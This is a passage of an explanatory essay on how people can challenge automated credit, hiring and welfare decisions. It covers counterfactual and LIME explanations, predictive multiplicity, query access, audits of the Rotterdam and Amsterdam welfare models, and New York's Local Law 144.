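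A credit score needs far less computation than a language model. If proving a score also took about 1,560 times as long as computing it, a score that takes a millisecond to compute would take less than two seconds to prove. Proving how the bank trained its model would be slower, but might still be practical. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) reports an overhead of about 4,000 times for training logistic regression, a simple kind of model that lenders have long used, on four gigabytes of data. At that rate, a model that takes one minute to train would take just under three days to prove, which a bank could manage once a year.

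Use of these proofs outside research has grown mainly in finance. Bamberger and colleagues cite private payments on blockchains and a tool the Dutch bank ING launched in 2017, which lets customers prove that a figure such as their income is within a required range without revealing it. The closest example of public-sector use they describe is a research programme at the US Defense Department. The proofs for visa lotteries, tax audits and bank stress tests are still proposals.

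For a credit model, the computing required is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Kroll and colleagues stress that an operator has to build these tools into a system from the beginning and cannot use them to fix a badly designed one afterwards. A bank would have to make every decision reproducible, publish its commitment before anyone applied, and accept that any later change to its model would leave a public trace.

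## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The loan applicant may know that the bank followed its rule and still not know why she was refused under it. Software can feed the model altered versions of her file and record how the score changes, which produces an explanation without revealing the model. Such explanations describe how the model behaves, but it is much less clear whether they can also show that its score for her was wrong. In Stewart's survey of court cases, a detailed explanation made little difference to who won.

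### Three ways to explain one refusal

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her file that would have led to approval. The method proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* is to search for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ(p̂(x′) − y′)² + d(x̃, x′).

Here p̂(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, y′ is the score she needs, and d(x̃, x′) is the distance between the altered file and the one the bank holds. The software increases λ, the weight on reaching y′, until the altered file's score is close enough to y′. To compare changes in different quantities, it divides each change by how far people typically are from the median for that quantity.

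Suppose the model would score her above 0.80 at any debt-to-income ratio up to 25%. The bank's file shows an income of $2,500 a month and debt payments of $875, including $375 for the car loan she has paid off. Her ratio would fall to 25% if her income rose by $1,000 or her payments fell by $250. If incomes typically differ from the median by $800 and payments by $250, dividing each change by its typical difference gives 1.25 for income and 1 for payments. The explanation will be about her payments, because that result is smaller. If incomes typically differ by $1,600, the result for income is only 0.625, and the explanation will be about her income.

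Her chance of finding the false entry depends on which explanation she gets and even on how it is worded. If the bank wrote that it would have approved her with payments of $625, she would see the mistake at once, because she pays only $500. If it wrote that her payments were $250 too high, she would probably take this as advice to pay off some debt.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", to explain the predictions of any model that sorts cases into classes. LIME estimates how much each feature counts by making many random variations on the applicant's file, scoring each one with the bank's model and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. The sum might show that each extra percentage point on her ratio lowers her score by 0.0075. Like the reasons in her refusal letter, this would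 not reveal the false 35%.

The weights apply only to files similar to hers, and LIME does not show how similar a file must be. The weights also depend on which variations the software happens to draw, so they can change from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines such sources of uncertainty and concludes that people should not overlook them.

An anchor is a rule that almost always fixes the decision, whatever else is in the file. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) required the decision to stay the same in at least 95% of the variations that satisfy the rule. For one model of loans on the website Lending Club, it found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. The applicant's anchor might be a ratio above 30% combined with a credit history shorter than three years. Since her ratio is 20%, she would then know that the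 bank had the wrong figure, but the bank could have told her that more simply by showing her the file.

In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw weighted sums or no explanation. This is good evidence that anchors help people understand a model, but even a person who correctly predicts that a model will refuse her may not know whether it should.

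### What intuition adds

A description of a model becomes an objection only when someone judges that the model should behave differently. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that people usually rely on intuition to make that judgement, often without noticing. They call a model inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why those rules should hold. Explanation methods and the credit laws that require lenders to give reasons both deal almost entirely with inscrutability.

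Intuition works well in obvious cases. Ribeiro and colleagues found an anchor for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The model predicted rearrest for black, unmarried men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail, and most readers would agree without further evidence.

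Other patterns are harder to judge. Suppose LIME showed that the bank's model lowers the scores of people who apply late at night. The applicant might think this absurd, or might guess that such people are short of money and in a hurry. Selbst and Barocas point out that machine learning is valuable partly because it finds real patterns that nobody would have guessed, and that such patterns are "simply strange", neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. They recommend judging these patterns by looking beyond the model to records of how its developers built it, including the options the developers considered and rejected.

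### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the applicant's intuition is correct and ask what she can then prove. They match each kind of explanation with a common intuition. A counterfactual may conflict with the belief that very similar people should get the same decision. LIME may show that a feature pushes the score in the wrong direction, and an anchor may show that the system treats something as decisive when a person would consider it outweighed by other facts.

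The researchers illustrate the first two conflicts with a model trained on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money raised this applicant's score, though most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The case is extreme because the researchers searched all the refused applicants for the smallest change that reversed a decision. The model was also poor. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

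Even such a striking conflict does not prove that this refusal was wrong. According to their theorem on counterfactuals, if two people with nearly the same features deserve the same decision and the model gives them different ones, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the other person's.

Their counterexample has a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals a person's true probability of repayment. The bank lends to people who score above 0.5, but its faulty model gives a score of 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. A woman with x = 0.20 scores 0.40 and is refused. The refusal is correct, because only 20% of people like her repay. A man with x = 0.26 scores 0.52 and gets a loan, which is a mistake. The woman could truthfully say that the bank lends to someone almost identical to her and that they deserve the same treatment, but the correct decision would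 be to refuse them both.

LIME gives even weaker grounds for calling a decision wrong. Around x = 0.6, the same model lowers people's scores as x rises, although people with a higher x are more likely to repay. LIME would reveal this fault, but the fault causes no wrong decisions in this range, because everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7 gets a loan and deserves one.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer models that people can read directly, even though such models may be less accurate. A readable model would free the applicant from the uncertainties of LIME, but it would not solve this problem. The model in the counterexample is a one-line formula, and someone who had read it would still need to know how often people at 0.20 and 0.26 repay.

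With that knowledge, the woman's argument could succeed. If the bank's records showed that most people at 0.26 repay, the bank would have been right to lend to the man, and if she deserves the same decision, it would have been wrong to refuse her. She would have used the explanation to find whom to compare herself with, and the repayment records to prove the decision wrong.

She would also have to defend the claim that they deserve the same decision. A bank with a threshold of 0.80 will treat people who score 0.799 and 0.801 differently even if its model is perfect. Other intuitions can fail too. A higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but Freiesleben and colleagues note that very high incomes may come with irregular cash flow.

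An error in a similar case may still be enough reason to review a decision. Huang and Grote would start a review whenever there is a serious possibility of error, and a refusal that would become an approval if the applicant asked for slightly more money seems to meet that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such cases can be a starting point, but warn that they are weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong, because most models make errors somewhere.

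### Forbidden reasons

An explanation can prove more when a person complains that a decision rested on a forbidden reason, because she does not then need to show that the model misjudged her. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. His challenge required that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also needed evidence that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work, which he could take from earlier job reports. An explanation showing that he would have got an interview had he been white might have been enough by itself.

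The difficulty is finding the right counterfactual. An employer's model might still reject a black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but interview her if she were a white man. Someone who tested race and sex separately would miss this. With five such yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to test. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* also warns that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, although one that changes it does show that the decision depended on race.

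Huang and Grote describe two other ways a decision can fail. One is a false entry or faulty calculation, which a counterfactual will reveal only if it involves the wrong figure. The other is a sound general pattern that does not fit the person. They imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man, Yaojun, because he is a vegan and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet would help him only if he already knew a good deal about nutrition and his own illness.

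### One decision, many explanations

Different explanations of the same decision can all be true. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* shows how much an explanation depends on the way distance is measured between the real case and a hypothetical one. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then asked what changes to those inputs would have given each student an average prediction.

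One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. A simple measure of distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 5.3, far above the usual maximum of 4, and an exam score of 28.9. A measure that allowed for how widely each quantity varies left the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white. The student and the model were the same in both cases, so the choice of distance measure determined whether the explanation was mainly about grades or the exam.

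Huang and Grote borrow the term *explanation hacking* for decision makers choosing, from many true explanations, the ones that suit themselves. For example, a bank worried about complaints could always tell people to earn more. Huang and Grote infer this risk from the incentives and do not document a lender that has done it.

A dishonest operator could also manipulate the explanations that LIME and similar methods produce. These methods learn about a model by sending it altered files, so an operator who could recognise those files could score them with a more defensible model. Stewart raises the same concern about tests that applicants run themselves and compares the deception to cheating on emissions tests.

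### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the bank's own standards, can justify reversing a decision. The first is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree. This can result from choices as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training.

Suppose the bank trains 20 equally good models, and all of them use correct data about the applicant. Thirteen refuse her and seven approve. Nobody knows which decision is correct, but there are only two possibilities:

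- If refusal is correct, the 7 models that approve her are wrong, a share of 7/20 = 0.35.
- If approval is correct, the 13 models that refuse her are wrong, a share of 13/20 = 0.65.

Either way, at least 35% of the models are wrong about her. In general, where d is the epistemically correct decision and d̂ is the decision of a model drawn at random from those the bank might have trained,

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}.

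This probability applies to a model drawn at random, but the bank's actual model has already refused her and is either right or wrong. The bound would also be 0.35 if 13 models approved her and 7 refused, although she would then have a much better argument. As things stand, the bank can reply that most of its models give the same result.

Twenty models are also a small sample. If 7 out of 20 approve her, the share of approvals among all the models the bank might have trained could plausibly be from about 18% to 57%. More models would narrow that range. The bank could also cheat by training 20 near-copies. To prevent this, Freiesleben and colleagues want a random sample of all plausible, high-performing models, built by the bank without reference to the person's own data.

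Agreement among the models does little to prove that a decision was right. If the bank gave all 20 the false ratio of 35%, they might all refuse her, in which case the bound would be zero. Models that share a bad proxy can also agree. Twenty versions of the health software that predicted costs might all have ranked the same sick patients too low.

Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as grounds for reversal unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used, but they do not say how much multiplicity is enough to reverse a refusal. A bound of 0.35 seems too weak to require a loan, but it does show that the bank's data and methods cannot settle her case, which gives a loan officer good reason to consider evidence the models lacked. Freiesleben and colleagues also give no figures on how often equally good credit models disagree about a person, so it is hard to say how many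 applicants this would help.

### False data and missing facts

An applicant can have a much stronger case when the bank used false data about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is correct, and she shows that her true data would have led to a different decision, then the original decision was wrong. The bank can reject this conclusion only by questioning whether the model is correct, even though it relies on the same model for every other applicant.

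If a rerun with her true ratio gives 0.84, the bank should approve her. If it gives 0.78, the refusal stands despite the false entry. Other errors may be harder to find, because the bank may have records she has never seen, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name.

Sometimes the data are correct but leave out important information, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *overruling evidence*. Suppose she is one of 100 applicants who have the same values for every feature the model uses, and 73 of them would repay. Twenty of the 100, including her, have just signed a permanent contract for a better-paid job, which the model doesn't take into account. Of those 20, 18 would repay, so her probability of repayment is 0.90 once the bank considers the contract. The score of 0.73 was accurate given the information the model had. Yaojun's thalassaemia is evidence of the same kind.

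Freiesleben and colleagues offer a supporting theorem that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. The proof relies on the idea that the best possible prediction makes the fewest errors. That holds at a decision threshold of 0.5 but can fail at 0.80. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have at least a 0.80 chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have a 0.82 chance. The bank approves them all, and 18 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 with a 0.78 chance and 50 with a 0.86 chance. The bank now refuses the first 50, of whom 39 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 7 default. Wrong decisions have risen from 18 to 46.

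The argument holds if we count costs instead of errors. A bank that lends only when the probability of repayment is above 0.80 in effect treats a default as four times as costly as turning away a reliable borrower. With that weighting, the cost in this example falls from 72 to 67. In general, good use of further evidence never increases the expected cost. This still supports letting people submit new facts, though doing so may not reduce the number of wrongful refusals.

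The theorem also assumes that the bank learns the new fact about everyone. But on appeal, people choose what to submit, and an applicant whose job ends in March is unlikely to mention it. The bank may also have no records showing how often people with new contracts repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that such records may be missing, and say that the applicant then has to explain why the new fact changes her prospects and the two sides usually have to negotiate. Overruling evidence comes closest to showing that she would repay, but it also depends most on the judgement of whoever hears her appeal.

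### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Three recent proposals would let people put their own questions to a model. All of them keep its formula secret.

| | What-if access | Repeated counterfactual queries | Counterfactual interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Freiesleben and colleagues | Huang and Grote | Stewart |
| What a person may test | A limited set of relevant inputs that she chooses | A limited number of her own suspicions | Up to 50 variations, with standard ones set by regulators |
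| What she learns | The model's estimate for each input | Whether the decision would change | A score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank |
| Help she gets | None specified | A case worker and a summary of the model | Standard tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testers |
| What a telling result leads to | Reversal, if she proves that her corrected data are true | A review | An appeal in which the organisation must justify the difference |

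What-if access suits the loan applicant best. Freiesleben and colleagues would also have the bank tell her which personal data it used. She could then find the false ratio, enter the true one and see the result, perhaps with a single query.

Huang and Grote are more concerned with people who do not know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have realised that it mattered for a personality test. Huang and Grote compare the case worker to a doctor who finds the cause of a headache by asking about things the patient would not have thought to mention. Someone who had handled many refusals might likewise ask the applicant about old loans before using any queries.

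Stewart gives the most detail about procedure. A person would have 30 days after a refusal to request access, and the organisation would have to run her tests on the version of the model that made the decision. Regulators would list variations that should not matter, such as another way of writing a name or address. She could appeal if a variation changed the decision or moved her rank by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 points near the threshold. She could also appeal if three or more changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

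Stewart's example is Maria Gonzalez, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Changing her name to Michael Gordon instead raises it to 0.58.

The theorem about nearby errors applies here too. If the two versions of Maria's application deserve the same score, one of the scores must be wrong, but that could be the 0.71. The employer might say that the versions differ in substance, since someone who graduated in 1991 could have 20 more years of experience. Stewart allows for such replies, because a difference leads to an appeal, not automatic reversal, and a person decides whether the variation should have mattered. If the model lowered Maria's score because of her age and the law forbids that, she doesn't need to prove which score was accurate.

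The specific limits are less well supported. Stewart chose 15 points partly to stay above ordinary noise, which was 2 to 5 points in informal tests of commercial systems, and suggests that regulators adjust the figure for each field. Stewart estimates that a limit of 10 points would make about 40% of variations grounds for appeal, while a limit of 20 would make about 8% grounds for appeal.

### What queries could reveal, and what they would cost

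Each answer also reveals something about the model. Huang and Grote warn that people could use many answers to reconstruct it or infer sensitive information. They therefore accept a limit on queries, even though more queries would give people a better chance of finding an error.

Stewart's limit of 50 queries would not protect a simple model. In a logistic regression, a simple conversion turns the score into a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so a model with 20 features has 21 unknown numbers. Someone who knew the features and received exact scores could work out all of them from 21 well-chosen queries.

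A bank could reduce the risk by returning only "approve" or "refuse" for most queries. The applicant would still learn whether correcting her ratio changes the decision. She could also find the cutoff ratio to the nearest percentage point with about seven queries, since each answer halves the remaining range. Knowing the cutoff would not help her cheat if the bank checks her debts.

People could also pool their queries. A hundred applicants with 50 each would have 5,000. Stewart proposes both limits that apply across applications and software that looks for coordinated patterns. Huang and Grote also worry about fairness between applicants, since those who are already well off may find it easier to use what they learn to improve their scores. This is an argument for giving everyone similar help, as a case worker would.

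Stewart wants regulators to stop organisations from cheating by running unannounced tests with unusual variations and penalising any company that treats test files differently from real ones. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues describe could also help. If the bank had sealed its model before she applied, it could prove that each answer came from the same model that refused her.

The proposals would differ greatly in cost. Stewart expects testing systems to add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a model, based on comparisons with handling a dispute over an American credit report ($5 to $10) and answering a European request for personal data (€15 to €50). Case workers would cost much more, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is reasonable. Training 20 credit models might take little computing time, since the bank could use the same 20 for every applicant, but Freiesleben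 and colleagues note that each one would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the original. They add that it may be doubtful whether a decision maker that cannot afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all.

A bank could start with the cheapest steps, showing each refused applicant her file and rerunning the model on any entry she proves false. It could reserve the 20 models and the case worker for refusals that are close to the threshold or have especially serious consequences. The applicant still could not learn from these steps whether the bank should count a late payment as a failure to repay, or how often people with a score of 0.73 repay their loans. Someone has to examine the records of many borrowers to answer those questions.

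## What can an audit show that one person cannot?

The loan applicant can check her own file, but she can't learn from it whether the bank's model underrates everyone with a short credit history. Some faults appear only when someone compares many decisions. An audit is an examination of a system's records or behaviour, usually by someone other than its operator, and consists mainly of such comparisons.

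### An error that no single file contains

Suppose the bank used to lend to anyone who scored above 0.70, so it knows what became of past borrowers who scored 0.73. An auditor looks up 2,000 of them.

| Past borrowers who scored 0.73 | Number | Repaid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 1,000 | 730 | 73% |
| Short credit history | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,580 | 79% |

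The score is accurate for people with long histories but too low for people with short ones. Under its own threshold of 0.80, the bank should lend to people with short histories who score 0.73, but it refuses them all. An auditor who looked only at the combined figure of 79% would miss this, because that figure is just below the threshold. A single borrower could not find the fault either. If she repaid, that would prove little, since 73 in 100 would have repaid even if the score had been right.

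The bad proxy in the health software also stayed hidden because no patient could compare her illnesses with those of other people who had the same score.

A fixed discriminatory rule can be easier to find. The EEOC (2022), the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, accused the tutoring company iTutorGroup of programming its software to reject more than 200 older applicants. The case appears from the court record to have begun with one person, though Stewart credits the agency's success to patterns in many applicants' results. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 whom the software had rejected applied again with a more recent birth date and got an interview. K-12 Dive reports that she waited about a day and changed nothing else.

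The applicant could tell from her two applications that her birth date mattered, but not where the cutoff was, whether men had a different one, or how many other people the software had rejected. The agency alleged that the software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

The test worked because the rule was simple. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that many reports called this the agency's first case about artificial intelligence, although the software only asked for a date of birth and rejected people by age. If a learned model had lowered older people's scores by 0.02, most of them would have got the same answer with either birth date, and the harm would have been visible only in the totals across all applicants.

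### What the auditor gets to see

Audits differ in how much the operator lets the auditor examine. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's inner workings, such as the weight of each feature. *Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, documents, internal tests and details of how people use the system. The table applies these levels to the applicant's five possible disputes, with each column adding to the one before.

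| What she disputes | Outputs only | With the model | With training data and documents too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data about her | Whether a correction would change the result | How much each entry counted | Where a disputed entry came from |
| The quantity the model predicts | Nothing directly | Very little | How the bank defined repayment |
| The model | Whether it scores similar people differently | Which features cause the difference | How often it misjudges each group, if the records include outcomes |
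| The threshold | Roughly where it lies | Exactly where it lies | The bank's reasons for it |
| Whether the bank followed its stated rule | Whether today's system repeats her result | Whether the model on file gives her result | Which version the bank used that day |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. This access gives them concrete evidence about the particular system, lets them test situations that have not yet arisen, and still works if the developer switches to another kind of model. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than this, because other kinds of access allow much closer scrutiny. They also want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results. The two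 positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum.

An outsider can sometimes use other records to make up for limited access. ProPublica tested COMPAS without seeing its formula by comparing its scores with later arrests. But the less an auditor sees, the more easily an operator can dispute the method. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes many such disputes largely to auditors' limited access.

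### Operators who know about the test

Cen and Alur say black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the operator treats the auditor's cases like any others.

An operator can also cheat without changing the model, by choosing which records to hand over. Suppose 45% of a bank's female applicants earn more than $3,000 a month, and the model approves most of those and few of the rest. If the auditor asks for 50 women's files, the bank can raise women's approval rate by supplying 28 from the better-paid group. That is 56% of the sample, and the difference from 45% could easily be chance. In a sample of 5,000 files, the same difference would be too large to pass as chance. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that an operator can build samples that look representative and pass a fairness test that the full data would fail. It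 advises auditors not to let the operator pick the sample and finds that a larger sample is the most effective protection.

An operator can tailor its system to a published test. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models an online platform that knows the auditor's procedure, scoring rule and pass mark, and recommends whatever serves it best while still passing. The platform might replace one item with another that is just as harmful but scores better.

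The operator can also wait until a one-time audit is over and then change its model for the worse, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out. A cryptographic commitment to the audited model would expose such a change, but it would not expose a badly chosen sample.

### Two Dutch welfare models

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries for the code, model and training data of similar systems. Only Rotterdam provided all three, and it released the training data by accident, in the source code of some charts.

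The model used 315 inputs, including age, languages and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how they isolated the effect of each input. To test gender, they made two copies of the training data, changed everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth of the original data.

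Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above that line, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several traits, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above it as a single Dutch man. Yet changing gender alone moved the average score by only about 0.02. A woman who changed only the gender in her own file would probably have seen a tiny change in her score and the same result.

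The training data revealed a fault that queries alone could not have explained. Age influenced the score more than anything else, and younger people received higher risk scores, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative dataset would have included about 880.

However, the city withheld the column that recorded whether investigators had found fraud, so Braun and colleagues could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. Even with that column, they would have had to ask whether some groups had more recorded fraud because investigators had looked harder at them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have exposed its biases before anyone used it.

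Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model and gave the journalists its code and documents without a fight. This model had 15 inputs, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
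| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who gave no cause for investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first two rows suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against the Dutch. As in the dispute over COMPAS, the verdict depends on which measure of fairness the auditor chooses. Amsterdam chose the measure in the first row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

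The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to some past cases and less to others according to nationality. In tests, the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, though the gap between parents and other people grew. From June to August 2023 the city tried the new version on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It also increased investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

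The retrained model had passed the city's chosen test on earlier data, so an audit based only on that result would have approved it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could become a template for auditing public systems, but admits that it required trust. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign of invented figures, but could not rule them out.

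### New York's compulsory audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses this software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The 80% guideline in American employment law applies to this ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish it and still comply.

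Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found only 13 different ones. They could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers essentially decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition.

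For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published by early November 2024. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit, although an industry report found that over 98% use software to track applicants.

Many of the audits reveal little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own decisions. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to include results from the same analyses. About 16% of reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and the scores in one audit came from a random number function.

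Missing data caused a more common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

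Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. If all 25 are women the tool rejected, the women's rate is 45/125 = 36% and the ratio falls to 0.72. If all 25 are women it selected, the ratio rises to 1.12. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recognise that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

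The city did little to check the audits. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the law's first two years and in December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect the department to be more aggressive about enforcement in general.

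### From a pattern to one decision

Stewart observes that an applicant cannot use a finding of "3% disparate impact" to contest her own refusal. If a bank approves 60% of men and 57% of women, some women may have lost loans because of the difference, but the percentages do not show which ones.

Evidence about accuracy can help the applicant more. If 85% of past borrowers with short histories and scores of 0.73 repaid, she can argue that 0.85 is a better estimate of her chance of repaying than 0.73, and so she qualifies for a loan under the bank's own threshold. The bank could reply that she belongs to a smaller group that repays less often, such as people with short histories and high debts. But it would have to produce figures for that group, and she could answer that her debts are not high.

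An audit is much less likely to uncover that the applicant's file still lists a car loan she has paid off. If 50 of the bank's 10,000 files contain a false debt, an auditor could truthfully report that 99.5% of them are correct. That might satisfy a regulator, but the applicant's file would still be wrong.

People also need to know that a system was used to judge them. Rotterdam paused its model in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A woman who later read the journalists' findings might have been unable to tell whether the model had caused the investigation into her benefits.

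Even a successful case may not reverse anyone's rejection. The iTutorGroup lawsuit ended in a court-approved settlement, the *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023). The company denied the allegations and the court made no findings of fact. The company paid $365,000 to be shared among applicants allegedly rejected for their age in March and April 2020. Split equally among 200 people, that would be $1,825 each. The company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, and it had to invite the rejected applicants to reapply, and interview those who did, only if it started hiring there again.

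Stewart sees individual and collective evidence as complementary, because one person's test can prompt an investigation whose findings support other people's claims. In the iTutorGroup case, for example, one woman's second application led to a complaint, and the agency's lawsuit then won money for people who may never have suspected that a rule had rejected them.

### Do audits protect the operator?

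Critics fear that auditing becomes a ritual. Stewart cites Michael Power's *The Audit Society* and Lauren Edelman's *Working Law*, which warn that formal procedures can make an organisation's practices look legitimate without changing them. An employer could then answer a rejected candidate by pointing to its audit.

The New York audits give this fear some support. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect. Another audit marked every result green, although it relied entirely on test data.

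Stewart replies that letting people test a system themselves is harder to turn into a ritual than a static disclosure, because it produces evidence that regulators can check independently. Even a poor audit has some of this value if it is published. The comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because the companies had posted their documents. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to make such checks easier by requiring a central public archive, a standard format and the preservation of old audits, which some employers had overwritten. They also want audits to cover demographic categories beyond race and sex.

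Amsterdam tested its model on real applications and dropped it after seeing the results, so the tests were more than a ritual. An employer in New York can rely on other companies' data for its audit, and the law does not require it to stop using a tool that gets a bad result. The objection that audits are a ritual therefore applies mainly when the operator has a large say over the evidence and a failed audit has no consequences.

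Stricter enforcement would fix only part of this. DLA Piper puts the maximum penalty under Local Law 144 at $1,500 per violation per day, which could persuade more employers to commission and publish proper audits. But on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites complaints about employers that failed to meet requirements such as the bias audit. If the software wrongly rejected a candidate, she could report a missing audit and the employer could be fined, but this law would not require the employer to reconsider her application.

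## How can a score be challenged under European and British law?

European data protection law lets rejected people do more for themselves than New York's audit law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, people can see the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. If software alone made an important decision, they can usually ask for a person to review it. Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the Union, and rewrote the part on automated decisions in February 2026.

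Suppose the loan applicant lives in Germany, where the rules changed in November 2026. She can ask for her data, ask the bank to reconsider, complain to a data protection authority or sue. She may take these steps in any order, but asking for her data first makes sense because it may give her evidence for the others.

### Getting the file

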